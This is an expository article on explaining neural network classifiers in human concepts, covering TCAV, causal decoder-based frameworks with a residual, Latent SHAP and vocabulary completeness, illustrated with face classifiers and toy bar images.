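# Explaining neural networks in human concepts with an invertible decoder from concepts to inputs

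## Why explain a network in concepts and not in pixels or tokens

Explainable artificial intelligence looks for understandable reasons behind the outputs of trained models. A neural network computes with raw numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, or with tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model splits text into. People instead give reasons such as "the man has gray hair" or "the review complains of slow service", and concept-based methods explain a network in these terms. Some of these methods use a decoder, a function that builds an input from a list of concepts, and its inverse, which recovers the concepts from an input. One can then change a concept, build the changed input, and run the network on it to see whether the output changes.

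In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify photographs of faces as young or old, using CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity portraits. They then explained in two ways why the network classified a portrait of a man as young. First, they ran Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that counted most towards the chosen class, and the colour fell on the man's chin. Second, they had an image generator redraw the portrait with gray hair. The network classified the new picture as old, so the explanation was that gray hair would have changed the result.

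The heat map gives a location. A developer who had expected the network to rely on wrinkles around the eyes would learn something from it, but the map does not show whether the chin's shape, skin texture or any stubble mattered, or what the chin would have to look like for the output to be "old". The sentence about gray hair names a property and a change of outcome, but not the part of the picture the network used, and it covers only the change that someone thought of trying. It also depends on a generated picture. Bjøru and colleagues concede that their gray-haired faces came out worse than the others and that this may have contributed to the result.

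The heat map is also fragile. Bjøru's journal version, *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* (2026), replaced the original portraits with copies that had passed through the generator, for copyright reasons. The network still classified the man as young, but the heat map now highlighted his eyes and one ear instead of his chin.

### Features, concepts and vocabularies

The model $h$ is the trained network whose outputs we want to explain, and the input $x$ consists of the raw features given to $h$, which may be pixels, tokens or, in biology, gene counts. A feature attribution scores each raw feature by its contribution to the output $h(x)$. A heat map is a feature attribution drawn over a picture. An explanation is local if it concerns a single input, as both explanations of the man's portrait do, and global if it describes how $h$ behaves across a whole class or dataset.

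Feature attributions are as large as the data they explain. *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) used portraits of 128 by 128 pixels, so a heat map for one of them holds 16,384 scores, almost none of which means anything alone. The paper applied several attribution methods to one output of a network that predicts whether CelebA labels a face "attractive". The maps differed from one another, and none showed whether the person's age or gender influenced the result, which is probably the first thing an auditor would ask. Better maps would not help much, because pixel scores cannot separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as an object's size and shape. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that even a faithful map shows where the network focused but not what it focused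 on.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether such maps show people what a network relies on. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on photographs without captions, where its accuracy would fall if it had relied on the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified the more important of the two 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Workers were also about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered only two types of map, and Kim and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but neither fact easily explains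 a result this close to chance.

A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and recognise, such as "wears glasses". *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) uses a similar notion, something one can describe in natural language, from "ear" to "fluffy ear". It also quotes a stricter definition that requires a concept to be important for the model's decision. The stricter definition is awkward here because an explanation should show whether gray hair, for example, matters to $h$, and it is a valid finding that it does not.

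The vocabulary, written $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, is the set of concept variables that explanations can use. For the age classifier, these were gray hair, glasses, makeup, gender and youth, each with the value 0 or 1. The choice of vocabulary limits what explanations can reveal. If $h$ relied on the photograph's background, for example, an explanation could not show this without a variable for backgrounds.

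In this example people chose the concepts and labelled pictures for them. Other methods use an algorithm to find recurring directions or clusters in the network's internal activity, and people then work out what each one stands for, if anything. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes the trade-off for models that learn concepts during training: human labels give precise control over the concepts, while learning without labels discovers them automatically. A direction discovered automatically can strongly affect the network's output yet mean nothing to a person. It becomes a concept only when somebody can name it and recognise it in new inputs.

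### TCAV: the derivative along a concept

The best-known method for named concepts is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in the same paper. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) calls it the pioneer of its kind.

Suppose we want to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The network has no input for "striped", but its hidden layers, the computations between input and output, may encode whether an image contains stripes. TCAV splits the network at a hidden layer $\ell$. The first part, $f_\ell$, turns the input $x$ into a list of activations, and the second part, $g_{\ell,y}$, turns those activations into a score for class $y$, so the full network computes $h_y(x) = g_{\ell,y}(f_\ell(x))$.

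The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through $f_\ell$, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v_z$. The sensitivity of class $y$ to the concept, for one input, is the derivative of the class score along this vector:

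$$S_{y,z,\ell}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_{\ell,y}\big(f_\ell(x) + \epsilon v_z\big) - g_{\ell,y}\big(f_\ell(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_{\ell,y}\big(f_\ell(x)\big) \cdot v_z$$

In words: take the activations of a zebra photograph, push them a tiny distance towards "striped", and see whether the zebra score rises. If the layer had only two activations, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity would be 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive. The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which this happens,

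$$\mathrm{TCAV}_\ell(y, z) = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_y : S_{y,z,\ell}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_y|}$$

where $X_y$ is the set of inputs with label $y$. If the sensitivity is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. The result is a global explanation, one number for a class and a concept. Any set of pictures yields some vector, even a random set, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

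In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV confirmed some expected links ("red" for fire engines, "striped" for zebras) and revealed an unwanted one between the concept "female" and the class "apron". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more serious grade. This was consistent with the network's known error of often grading mild cases as moderate. On the captioned photographs, TCAV scores closely matched the ground truth. However, the fifty workers rated only heat maps, so the experiment does not show that people interpret TCAV scores better.

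Researchers still build on the method. *ConEx* (2026) uses concept vectors to draw heat maps for individual concepts, and computes each vector as the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) lists this calculation alongside logistic regression and the original default, a linear support vector machine, so the vector for a concept depends on how it is computed.

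Counting only the signs of the sensitivities is a weakness, because one barely above zero counts as much as a very large one. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces large variance in the scores to this all-or-nothing count, even where the vector varies little. Nicolson and colleagues found that a vector fitted to one concept can also respond to another. A vector for "striped" might also separate red things from the rest, so the score for stripes would include the effect of redness without anyone noticing. In a skin-cancer application, such overlap made the results impossible to interpret.

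The main difficulty for somebody who wants a sentence like the one about gray hair is that TCAV never produces an input with the concept changed. Kim and colleagues write that it "perturbs data points towards a human-relatable concept", but it perturbs a list of activations, and only by an infinitesimal amount. There may be no photograph whose activations equal $f_\ell(x) + \epsilon v_z$, so nobody can check by eye that the stripes, and only the stripes, have changed. A positive derivative also shows only that the score starts to rise, not whether the output would flip. Bjøru and colleagues found that TCAV ranked arched eyebrows first among the concepts that push a face towards "attractive", yet redrawing faces with arched eyebrows seldom changed the classifier's output. They suspect that TCAV picked up other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows in the photographs.

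### Seeing, doing and imagining

That suspicion concerns the difference between correlation and cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the standard terminology for this difference. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, illustrate it with a heated apartment. We can ask how likely the apartment is to be warm if we see that the heating is on, how likely it is to get warm if we turn the heating on, and what would have happened if we had kept the heating off.

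A toy model with invented numbers shows why these questions have different answers. Let a thermostat switch the heating on whenever the outdoor temperature is below 10 degrees, and let

$$\text{indoor} = 12 + 0.5 \times \text{outdoor} + 8 \times \text{heating} + u$$

where "heating" is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. A structural causal model is a set of such equations, each giving one variable as a function of its causes and an unobserved noise term. Here the noise term $u$ stands for whatever else affects the room, such as an oven or an open window. (The weather and the thermostat would have noise terms too; the example ignores them.)

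On a freezing day, when it is 0 degrees outside, the heating runs and the room reaches about 20 degrees. On a mild day, when it is 16 degrees outside, the heating is off and the room is again at about 20. Someone who only observed these two days would wrongly conclude that the heating does nothing. The weather is a confounder because it affects both whether the heating runs and how warm the room is, and here its influence happens to hide the heating's effect completely.

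An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. For example, do(heating = 0) replaces the thermostat's rule with the constant 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. At any given outdoor temperature, the room is 8 degrees warmer under do(heating = 1) than under do(heating = 0), an effect that observation alone did not show.

A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. Suppose that yesterday it was 0 degrees outside, the heating was on, and the room reached 21. How warm would the room have been with the heating off? Pearl's procedure first infers the noise from the facts. The equation without noise gives 20, but the room reached 21, so $u = 1$ (perhaps someone was baking). The procedure then applies do(heating = 0) and recomputes the temperature with the same noise, which gives 12 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 13. An average freezing day without heating would give 12, but the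 answer for yesterday is one degree higher because it includes yesterday's noise.

All of this assumes that the equations are right. If nobody had recorded the weather, we could not have found the 8 degrees from any amount of data on heating and room temperature. Carloni and colleagues point out that it is hard to verify in practice that there are no unmeasured confounders.

Portraits raise the same problem, because age brings both gray hair and wrinkles. A network that used only the wrinkles would still classify most gray-haired people as old, so someone comparing gray-haired with dark-haired portraits would wrongly conclude that the network uses hair colour. To test whether it does, one has to change the hair colour and leave the wrinkles as they are.

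Explainability researchers use "counterfactual" in a different sense. Their "counterfactual explanation" is the smallest change to an input that changes the model's output, and finding one requires a search but no causal model. Bjøru and colleagues call it a contrastive explanation to avoid confusion. A contrastive explanation always gives a change that would have altered the output, whereas a causal counterfactual may show that the output would have stayed the same, as when the same man, redrawn with glasses, was still classified as young. A contrastive search may also alter each feature as though it were independent of the others, while a causal counterfactual includes the effects of a change on other features, so a man made older in the model also becomes more likely to have gray hair. The two can coincide, as they do in the sentence about gray hair.

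Either way, somebody has to run the network $h$ on the changed case, and $h$ accepts only pixels. One can switch "gray hair" from 0 to 1 in the list of concepts that describes the man's portrait, but the changed list then has to be turned back into a portrait with the same man, pose and background, but gray hair. De Mijolla and colleagues design their method to meet this requirement by pairing a small set of meaningful features with an approximate mapping back to the input. The features alone may not be enough to reconstruct the input. Five yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 32 portraits, while a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, so something else has to supply everything about this man that the five concepts leave out.

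## The decoder from concepts and a residual to the input

The residual, written $w$, holds everything the concepts leave out, which for the man's portrait includes the shape of his face, the pose, the lighting and the background. Bjøru and colleagues assume that concepts and residual together determine the input completely, and that an inverse recovers both:

$$x = \alpha(z, w), \qquad \alpha^{-1}(x) = (z, w)$$

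Here $\alpha$ is the decoder and $\alpha^{-1}$ the encoder. The framework also contains the network $h$, with output $\hat{y} = h(x)$, and a structural causal model $M$ over the concepts. In $M$ for the age classifier, youth affects both gray hair and glasses.

To find out what $h$ would output if the man had gray hair, we encode his portrait, set gray hair to 1, and use $M$ to update any concepts that depend on hair colour (in this model there are none). We then decode the new list of concepts with the old residual and run $h$ on the resulting picture.

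Although $\alpha$ has an inverse, its causal interpretation runs only from concepts to input. Gray hair causes gray pixels in a portrait, but retouching the portrait doesn't change the person's hair. The network's output likewise differs from the fact it should predict, because the man's actual age is a cause of the portrait, while the output "young" is an effect of it. In the journal version, Bjøru and colleagues illustrate this with a network that gives the same output for every input. Such a network could be right about everyone in a dataset, yet changing a person's true age would change the portrait but not the output. The framework assumes nothing about the accuracy or architecture of $h$, so it can also explain a network that predicts poorly.

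### A world of 32 images

In a small invented example, every image is 8 by 8 pixels and white except for one full-length bar. The bar is horizontal or vertical, red or blue, and lies in one of eight rows or columns, which gives 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 images. Let $z$ = (orientation, colour), and let $w$ be the position, counted from the top or from the left. Each of the 4 × 8 = 32 pairs $(z, w)$ decodes to a different image, so $\alpha$ is one-to-one. Encoding a red horizontal bar in row 3 gives $z$ = (horizontal, red) and $w$ = 3. Changing red to blue in $z$ and decoding gives a blue horizontal bar in row 3.

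The inverse exists only for these 32 images. With three possible colours per pixel, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ 8 by 8 pictures, and nearly all of them, such as a picture with two bars, have no correct encoding. Similarly, we should not expect an encoder for portraits to handle a photograph of a cab.

Without $w$, there are only four descriptions for 32 images, and "horizontal and red" fits eight of them. A deterministic decoder builds one image per description, so it could build at most four images, and no inverse exists. If the decoder instead picked a row at random, changing a red bar in row 3 to blue might also move it to row 7. If the output of $h$ then changed, nobody could tell whether the colour or the position was responsible. With the position in $w$, images that share a description differ only in $w$, so $\alpha$ can be deterministic.

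A local explanation holds $w$ fixed because it concerns one image. Suppose that $h$ outputs 1 if the top-left pixel is blue and 0 otherwise. Changing a red bar to blue then changes the output from 0 to 1 if the bar is in row 1, but has no effect if it is in row 3. Fixing $w$ gives the correct answer for each image. A global explanation would average over the positions, giving the result that turning red bars blue changes the output in one case out of eight.

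The explanation never includes the residual $w$. In the toy world it could, since "row 1" means something to a person. But the residual of a portrait may consist of hundreds of numbers with no individual meaning, and nobody would learn anything from being told that the output would have been "old" if the 212th number had been 0.3. Bjøru and colleagues therefore allow interventions only on the concepts. An analyst who suspects that position matters can move it from $w$ into $z$. In the toy world, this would leave the residual empty, which is ideal in the framework but rarely feasible with real data.

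### What each assumption is for

The comparison is fair only if $\alpha$ and $h$ are both deterministic. Then any difference between $h(\alpha(z, w))$ and $h(\alpha(z', w))$ comes from the difference between $z$ and $z'$, because $w$ is the same in both.

The joint inverse recovers the concepts $z$ and the residual $w$ from the image $x$ alone, so we can start from a real image with no uncertainty about $z$ or $w$ to average over. A deterministic decoder may not have such an inverse. For example, if the bars could also be white, the 16 combinations of orientation and position with a white bar would all give the same blank picture, and no encoder could recover the bar's position from it.

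If the concepts $z$ and the residual $w$ are independent, the old residual can be kept after an intervention on the concepts. Bjøru and colleagues require this independence because the decoded image would otherwise misrepresent the effect of the change. If the intervention also shifts the residual, so that $p(w \mid do(z)) \neq p(w)$, the old $w$ no longer matches the new $z$. They also assume that $z$ and $w$ remain independent after decoding and re-encoding.

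The assumption fails if horizontal bars occur only in the top four rows, while vertical bars still occur in all eight columns. This leaves 24 images. The decoder is still deterministic and one-to-one on them, but $z$ and $w$ are no longer independent, since any position beyond 4 now implies a vertical bar. Applying do(orientation = horizontal) to a vertical bar in column 7 keeps $w$ fixed at 7, so the decoder has to draw a horizontal bar in row 7, which never occurs in the data. A decoder learned from the data would have no examples of such an image, and $h$ would probably not have been trained on one either.

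Whether row 7 is the right answer depends on why horizontal bars appear only at the top. Suppose that turning a bar horizontal moves it into the top half. Let $h$ output 1 for positions 1 to 4 and 0 otherwise, and let half of all bars be horizontal, with every allowed position equally likely for each orientation. Then 75 percent of all bars are in positions 1 to 4. Someone who assumes that position is independent of orientation would predict that 75 percent of outputs are 1 under both do(horizontal) and do(vertical), as if orientation had no effect. The true shares are 100 percent under do(horizontal) and 50 percent under do(vertical).

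Suppose instead that the same data arose because somebody deleted the pictures with horizontal bars in the lower rows. Orientation then has no influence on position, so row 7 is the right counterfactual, though the picture is still unfamiliar.

Redefining the residual does not help here. If $\alpha$ is one-to-one and $z$ and $w$ are independent, every description must combine with the same set of residual values and so fit the same number of images, but "horizontal and red" fits four images and "vertical and red" fits eight. Making position a concept and drawing an arrow from orientation to position in $M$ does help, if orientation really affects position. The framework permits this because concepts may depend on each other, as youth and gray hair do. The numbers inside $w$ may also depend on each other. Only dependence between the concepts and the residual causes trouble, and the age classifier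 probably has some, because its vocabulary includes gender but leaves stubble to the residual.

The last assumption is that the vocabulary is rich enough to expose at least part of the rule that $h$ follows. With the full set of 32 images and the network that outputs 1 for positions 1 to 4, intervening on orientation or colour never changes the output. Every explanation would correctly be "no effect", and the user would still know nothing about the rule. Whether a vocabulary is rich enough therefore depends on $h$, since the same two concepts would fully explain a network that detects blue bars.

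More than one decoder satisfies all these assumptions. They also hold if the columns are numbered from the right, but a horizontal bar in row 3 then becomes a vertical bar in column 6 instead of column 3.

### Weaker substitutes for a joint inverse

An exact inverse is not hard to find if it doesn't have to use named concepts. De Mijolla and colleagues use the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns without losing information. Researchers can use it to show that a network relies on fine texture rather than large shapes, but wave frequencies don't correspond to named concepts such as "gray hair". For named concepts, researchers usually have to use substitutes that lack some of the full framework's guarantees. The substitutes below are ordered from the one that preserves the most guarantees to the one that preserves the fewest, which is not necessarily the order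 of picture quality.

The mildest compromise is a decoder that one can invert only once $z$ is known. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, use an equation of this type inside their causal model, where a numerical concept equals a mean plus a spread times noise, and both the mean and the spread depend on the concept's causes. A decoder of the same form, for an input that is a single number, would be

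$$x = \mu(z) + \sigma(z)\,w, \qquad w = \frac{x - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}$$

Suppose the mean is 10 for $z = 0$ and 14 for $z = 1$, the spread is 2 in both cases, and we observe $x = 13$. Then $w = 1.5$ if $z = 0$, and $w = -0.5$ if $z = 1$. Both fit, so we can't determine the concept from the input alone. If we have a reliable label $z = 0$, we can compute the residual exactly, and the counterfactual for $z = 1$ is 14 + 2 × 1.5 = 17. A wrong label would make the residual wrong too. This matters little for a dataset that people have labelled carefully, but more for new inputs, where a classifier has to guess the labels.

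An approximate inverse needs no labels at the time of explanation, but encoding an input and decoding it without any changes returns a slightly different input. Strictly speaking, the explanation is then about the rebuilt input. If $h$ classifies the man's portrait as young but the rebuilt portrait as old, any result about gray hair is useless for explaining the original classification. The error is easy to measure by comparing the two portraits and $h$'s outputs for them.

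De Mijolla and colleagues tested a learned encoder and decoder on synthetic images with five known properties: shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The model they explained was a simple rule that counted white pixels in the top half of the image. Their explanations correctly attributed the result mostly to vertical position and size, although the decoder had learned its features without labels. On handwritten digits, the learned features were less well separated. Stroke thickness changed together with the size of the hole in the digit, which they acknowledge can slightly corrupt an explanation.

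An image editor has no separate residual. It takes the original picture and a new list of concepts, and returns a picture that should match the list and otherwise resemble the original. Parafita and Vitrià argue for this design because one list of concepts fits many pictures, so the generator needs the original as an "anchor". The editor computes $\alpha(z', x)$, with the whole input $x$ as the residual. This residual can't be independent of the old concepts, because $x$ contains them. To turn a red bar blue, for example, the editor must replace every trace of red. Bjøru and colleagues accept this violation in their experiments, which use the editor StarGAN as $\alpha$. They checked that the old concepts were gone only by looking at the pictures.

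It is also not obvious how to train an editor to preserve everything else. Parafita and Vitrià point out that comparing its output with the original pixel by pixel is inadequate. In the toy world, recolouring a bar changes 8 pixels, and turning a red bar from row 3 to column 3 changes 14, since the two bars share one pixel. An editor that made neither edit would change no pixels and get the best similarity score.

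### Latent SHAP: explaining without a decoder

The weakest substitute is a one-way map from inputs to concepts, such as a classifier that detects glasses and smiles, but it is also by far the easiest to obtain. Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) argue in *Latent SHAP* that useful concepts are usually abstractions, so many inputs share the same concepts and no inverse can exist. The framework addresses this objection with the residual, but it still requires a decoder that uses the residual, whereas Latent SHAP does not need a decoder.

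The method computes Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the concepts are the members and the network's output is the earnings. A concept's score is the change in output when it joins the concepts before it, averaged over all possible orders. Computing it requires outputs for mixed lists, in which some concepts take their values from the input under study and the rest from another input. De Mijolla and colleagues decode each mixed list and run $h$ on the result, while Bitton and colleagues estimate $h$'s output from inputs with similar concepts.

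They first assemble a reference set of inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, which they make by copying some raw features of the input under study into samples from the data. They run $h$ on each, and also the one-way map, written $c$ here. For a mixed list $z'$, the estimated output is a weighted average:

$$\hat{h}(z') = \frac{\sum_j e^{\pi_j}\, h(x_j)}{\sum_j e^{\pi_j}}, \qquad \pi_j = e^{-D(z',\, c(x_j))^2/\sigma^2}$$

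where $D$ is the distance between two lists of concepts and $\sigma$ a chosen width. Inputs whose concepts resemble $z'$ count for more. They do not count for much more, however. Since $\pi_j$ lies between 0 and 1, the formula gives the most similar input at most 2.7 times the weight of the least similar one, which pulls all the estimates towards the overall average.

Even with better weights, Latent SHAP has no residual to hold fixed, so it can give the same estimate for images whose true outputs differ. In the toy world, suppose that the reference set contains each of the 32 images once, that only exact matches count, and that $h$ again outputs 1 if the top-left pixel is blue. When a red vertical bar is changed to blue, the true output is 1 if the bar is in column 1 and 0 if it is in column 3. Latent SHAP would estimate 1/8 for both, the average over all blue vertical bars.

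The averages also bring back the problem of confounding. In the earlier example of 24 images without low horizontal bars, the network that outputs 1 for positions 1 to 4 has an average output of 1 for horizontal bars and 0.5 for vertical bars. Latent SHAP would therefore attribute to orientation an influence on the output that it does not have.

Bitton and colleagues tested Latent SHAP on synthetic data with eight features and a simple classifier. Their "concepts" were the data's eight principal components, which are computed from the features by an invertible formula, so they could compare Latent SHAP's scores with those obtained through the true inverse. With 200 background samples, the mean cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.93, where 1 means that they are proportional. It fell to between 0.78 and 0.9 when the researchers added a little noise to the one-way map. A simpler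 method, which computes scores for the raw features and then transforms the scores, did very poorly.

This is a good result for an easy case. The eight components determine the input completely, so nothing is left for a residual. The method is meant to handle concepts that leave out much of the input. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the scores, so it would not reveal it if every estimate were too close to the average.

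In a more realistic test, Bitton and colleagues explained a classifier that predicts the "attractive" label in CelebA, using 39 other labels as concepts. They had no inverse to compare with. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important concept with 50 background samples but was not in the top nine with 150. Across the dataset, the scores agreed well with the correlations between each label and attractiveness, for example for heavy makeup. Bitton and colleagues count this in the method's favour, but it is weak evidence, because a method that averages over similar faces would tend to reproduce such correlations even if $h$ were using something else that accompanies makeup.

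### Observational, internally causal and externally causal methods

Bjøru and colleagues first used the combination of $h$, $\alpha$ and $M$ to classify other people's explanation methods. They separate observational methods, which explain outputs without a causal model, from internally causal and externally causal methods. The thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* (2026), from the same university, defines internally causal methods as studying the direct effect of input features on the output. Externally causal methods study the indirect effect of real-world concepts, which reaches the output only through the input.

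TCAV is observational on this reading because it ignores causal relationships. Latent SHAP is also observational when it scores concepts. An experiment that blacks out part of a portrait and runs the network again is internally causal. The decoder framework is externally causal, and so is the earlier proposal by Parafita and Vitrià. Their proposal also combines a causal model of concepts with an image generator, but it estimates only average effects.

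An internally causal method has the advantage of studying $h$ itself, which anyone with access can run on any pixels. An externally causal method also needs $\alpha$ and $M$, which model how faces come to look as they do, so its explanation can be wrong even if $h$ ran correctly on every picture. For tables whose columns already hold concepts, such as income and age in a loan application, $x = z$ and there is nothing to decode, but $M$ must still describe how a change in one column would affect the others.

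## Choosing the concepts and deciding what is left to the residual

CelebA labels each portrait with 40 attributes, and Bjøru and colleagues used five of them to explain the age classifier. The other 35 stayed in the residual $w$, along with everything unlabelled about the faces. Someone has to write a causal model covering all the chosen concepts, and 40 yes-or-no concepts can combine in about a trillion ways, so a short list is hard to avoid.

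The list must contain the concepts that, when changed, move inputs across the decision boundary of $h$ and so change its output. The listed concepts must also be independent of everything left in $w$. Omitting a concept risks violating both requirements, because $h$ may rely on it and it may be correlated with a concept on the list.

Bjøru and colleagues picked the attributes that correlate most with the attribute the classifier should predict. This is a reasonable first filter, because a network tends to learn whatever predicts the labels in its training data. But the filter is based on the labels and not on $h$, so it can miss a concept that affects $h$ for some other reason. A direct test would change each candidate concept and measure the effect on the output, but this requires a decoder that already includes the concept.

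Bjøru and colleagues warn against listing only the concepts a good model would use, such as wrinkles and gray hair for an age classifier, because the explanations could then never reveal behaviour that nobody expected or wanted.

A list of only the concepts a researcher expects to matter can miss what a network relies on. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans. It was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their list of 30 concepts included sex, which explained more of the network's output than any other concept. Someone looking for signs of alcohol damage might have chosen only medical concepts and missed this. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 percent, so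 most of its original advantage over guessing had come from recognising men and women.

### When a concept is missing

Suppose the vocabulary contains "young" but not "gray hair", and we train a decoder on portraits in which older people often have gray hair. Nothing in the training separates the two, so the decoder may add gray hair whenever it makes a face older. This is a form of leakage, in which a concept variable carries information from outside the vocabulary.

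In an invented example, network A outputs "old" whenever it detects gray hair, and network B whenever it detects wrinkles. We want to explain why both classified a dark-haired young woman as young. We assume that old age always brings wrinkles and that, if she had been old, her hair would have been gray with probability 0.4. The table gives the probability that each network's output changes to "old".

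| Vocabulary | Intervention | Network A (gray hair) | Network B (wrinkles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| young | do(young = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| young, gray hair | do(young = 0) | 0.4 | 1 |
| young, gray hair | do(gray hair = 1) | 1 | 0 |

If "young" is the only concept listed, both networks get the same explanation, which attributes the output to age and omits hair. For network A, this explanation also overstates the effect of age, since ageing would have changed the output in only 40 percent of cases. Listing both concepts, with a decoder that separates them, makes the difference between the networks obvious.

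Age does turn hair gray, so one could defend the first explanation of network A, but that defence fails when the correlation has no causal basis. Age and gender are correlated in CelebA, and Bjøru and colleagues treat this as an accident of how the pictures were collected. If most of the older people in a dataset were men, and gender were missing from the vocabulary, a decoder might make a woman's face more masculine as it aged her. A network that relied on gender would then seem to rely on age. Worse, $h$ and the decoder are often trained on the same dataset, so the correlation that caused the network's mistake can also keep an auditor from noticing it.

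Listing the missing concept pushes the decoder to separate the two. StarGAN, the image editor that Bjøru and colleagues used, is trained with classifiers that check every listed concept and no others. If grayness is listed, a face that turns gray when the request was only to age it counts as an error.

Coarse concepts cause a similar problem. "Young" has only two values in CelebA, so a person's exact age is left to the residual. Bjøru and colleagues note that their editor pulls faces towards a typical young or typical old person even when the value of "young" stays the same. An edit meant only to add glasses may therefore make someone who is nearly old look younger. If the output changes, the explanation will attribute the change to the glasses, even if the difference in apparent age caused it.

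### Unmeasured confounding

When every pixel is fixed, nothing else can affect the output of a network that reads only pixels, but a vocabulary of concepts may omit something the network uses. If it omits wrinkles, for example, gray hair can be associated with the output of a network that uses only wrinkles. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, criticise earlier causal methods for assuming that there is no such unmeasured confounding between features and predictions. They argue that this assumption fails when the features are high-level properties.

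They instead learn a causal graph that allows any amount of unmeasured confounding among the features. The method only needs to query $h$, without access to its inner workings, and it can separate features that influence the output from features that are merely associated with it. By contrast, Bjøru and colleagues assume that no two concepts in their causal model $M$ share an unobserved cause.

A decoder that separates the concepts should in principle avoid the problem, but one trained on confounded pictures may change the wrinkles along with the hair color. The graph of Sani and colleagues avoids that risk, but a graph alone is not enough to determine what would have happened to one man's portrait if his hair had been gray.

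### Direct and total effects

Even with a perfect decoder, a concept's score can depend on which other concepts are listed. A concept's total effect includes everything that changes as a result of changing it. Its direct effect is what remains when we hold the other listed concepts fixed.

Suppose a network computes an age score by adding 4 points for gray hair, 5 for wrinkles and 5 for glasses. Suppose also ageing a person raises the chance of gray hair by 0.5, of wrinkles by 0.8 and of glasses by 0.2. On average, ageing then adds 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 7 points to the score.

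If "young" is the only concept, all 7 points are its direct effect. If we add gray hair and glasses to the vocabulary, the direct effect drops to the 4 points that come from wrinkles. If we also add wrinkles, it drops to 0, because every physical sign of age now has its own variable. The network and the total effect of 7 stay the same throughout. Bjøru and colleagues use the same sequence of vocabularies to argue that the total effect is the more reliable measure.

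Methods that change concepts one at a time, as if they were independent, report direct effects. Two audits of the same network can therefore give "young" very different scores because one used a longer list of concepts. An auditor could even make the influence of age disappear by listing enough of its signs. Total effects don't depend on the list in this way, provided that $M$ is correct and the decoder draws unlisted signs of age as often as ageing causes them. But total effects can't be added up to a whole, because the total effect of age already includes part of the effect of gray hair, and the sum would count that part twice.

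Direct effects are still useful for checking the vocabulary. If "young" has a large direct effect after we have listed gray hair and glasses, the network responds to some other sign of age, which would be worth adding.

### Measuring how much the vocabulary covers

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a score for a whole set of concepts. As in TCAV, they split the network at a layer $\ell$ into $f_\ell$ and $g_{\ell,y}$ and treat each concept as a direction in the space of activations. For an input $x$, the list $s(x)$ records how strongly the activations point in each of these directions, ignoring weak matches. A function $r$ then tries to rebuild the activations from this list alone, and the rest of the network makes its prediction from the rebuilt version. The completeness score is

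$$\eta = \frac{\sup_r P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} g_{\ell,y'}(r(s(x)))\big] - a_0}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(x)\big] - a_0}$$

where $y$ is the true label and $a_0$ the accuracy of random guessing. The top line is the best accuracy that the concepts alone allow, and the bottom line is the accuracy of the original network, both measured from the level of guessing. If the network is right 90 percent of the time, the concepts allow 70 percent, and guessing gives 10, the score is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network as $r$.

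The score $\eta$ measures a set of concepts as a whole rather than each concept separately. Suppose that a network outputs 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present, and that each is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing only one concept is no better than guessing, so $\eta$ is 0, but knowing both raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues extend this example to any number of concepts, where omitting a single one still reduces the score from 1 to 0. They add that TCAV might overlook such concepts because it relies on a derivative.

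The score can be high even if the concepts mean nothing to people, because a long enough list of arbitrary directions could preserve nearly all the information in the layer. Yeh and colleagues note that if the score is high but the concepts make no sense, the network's decisions may be based on something that is hard to explain.

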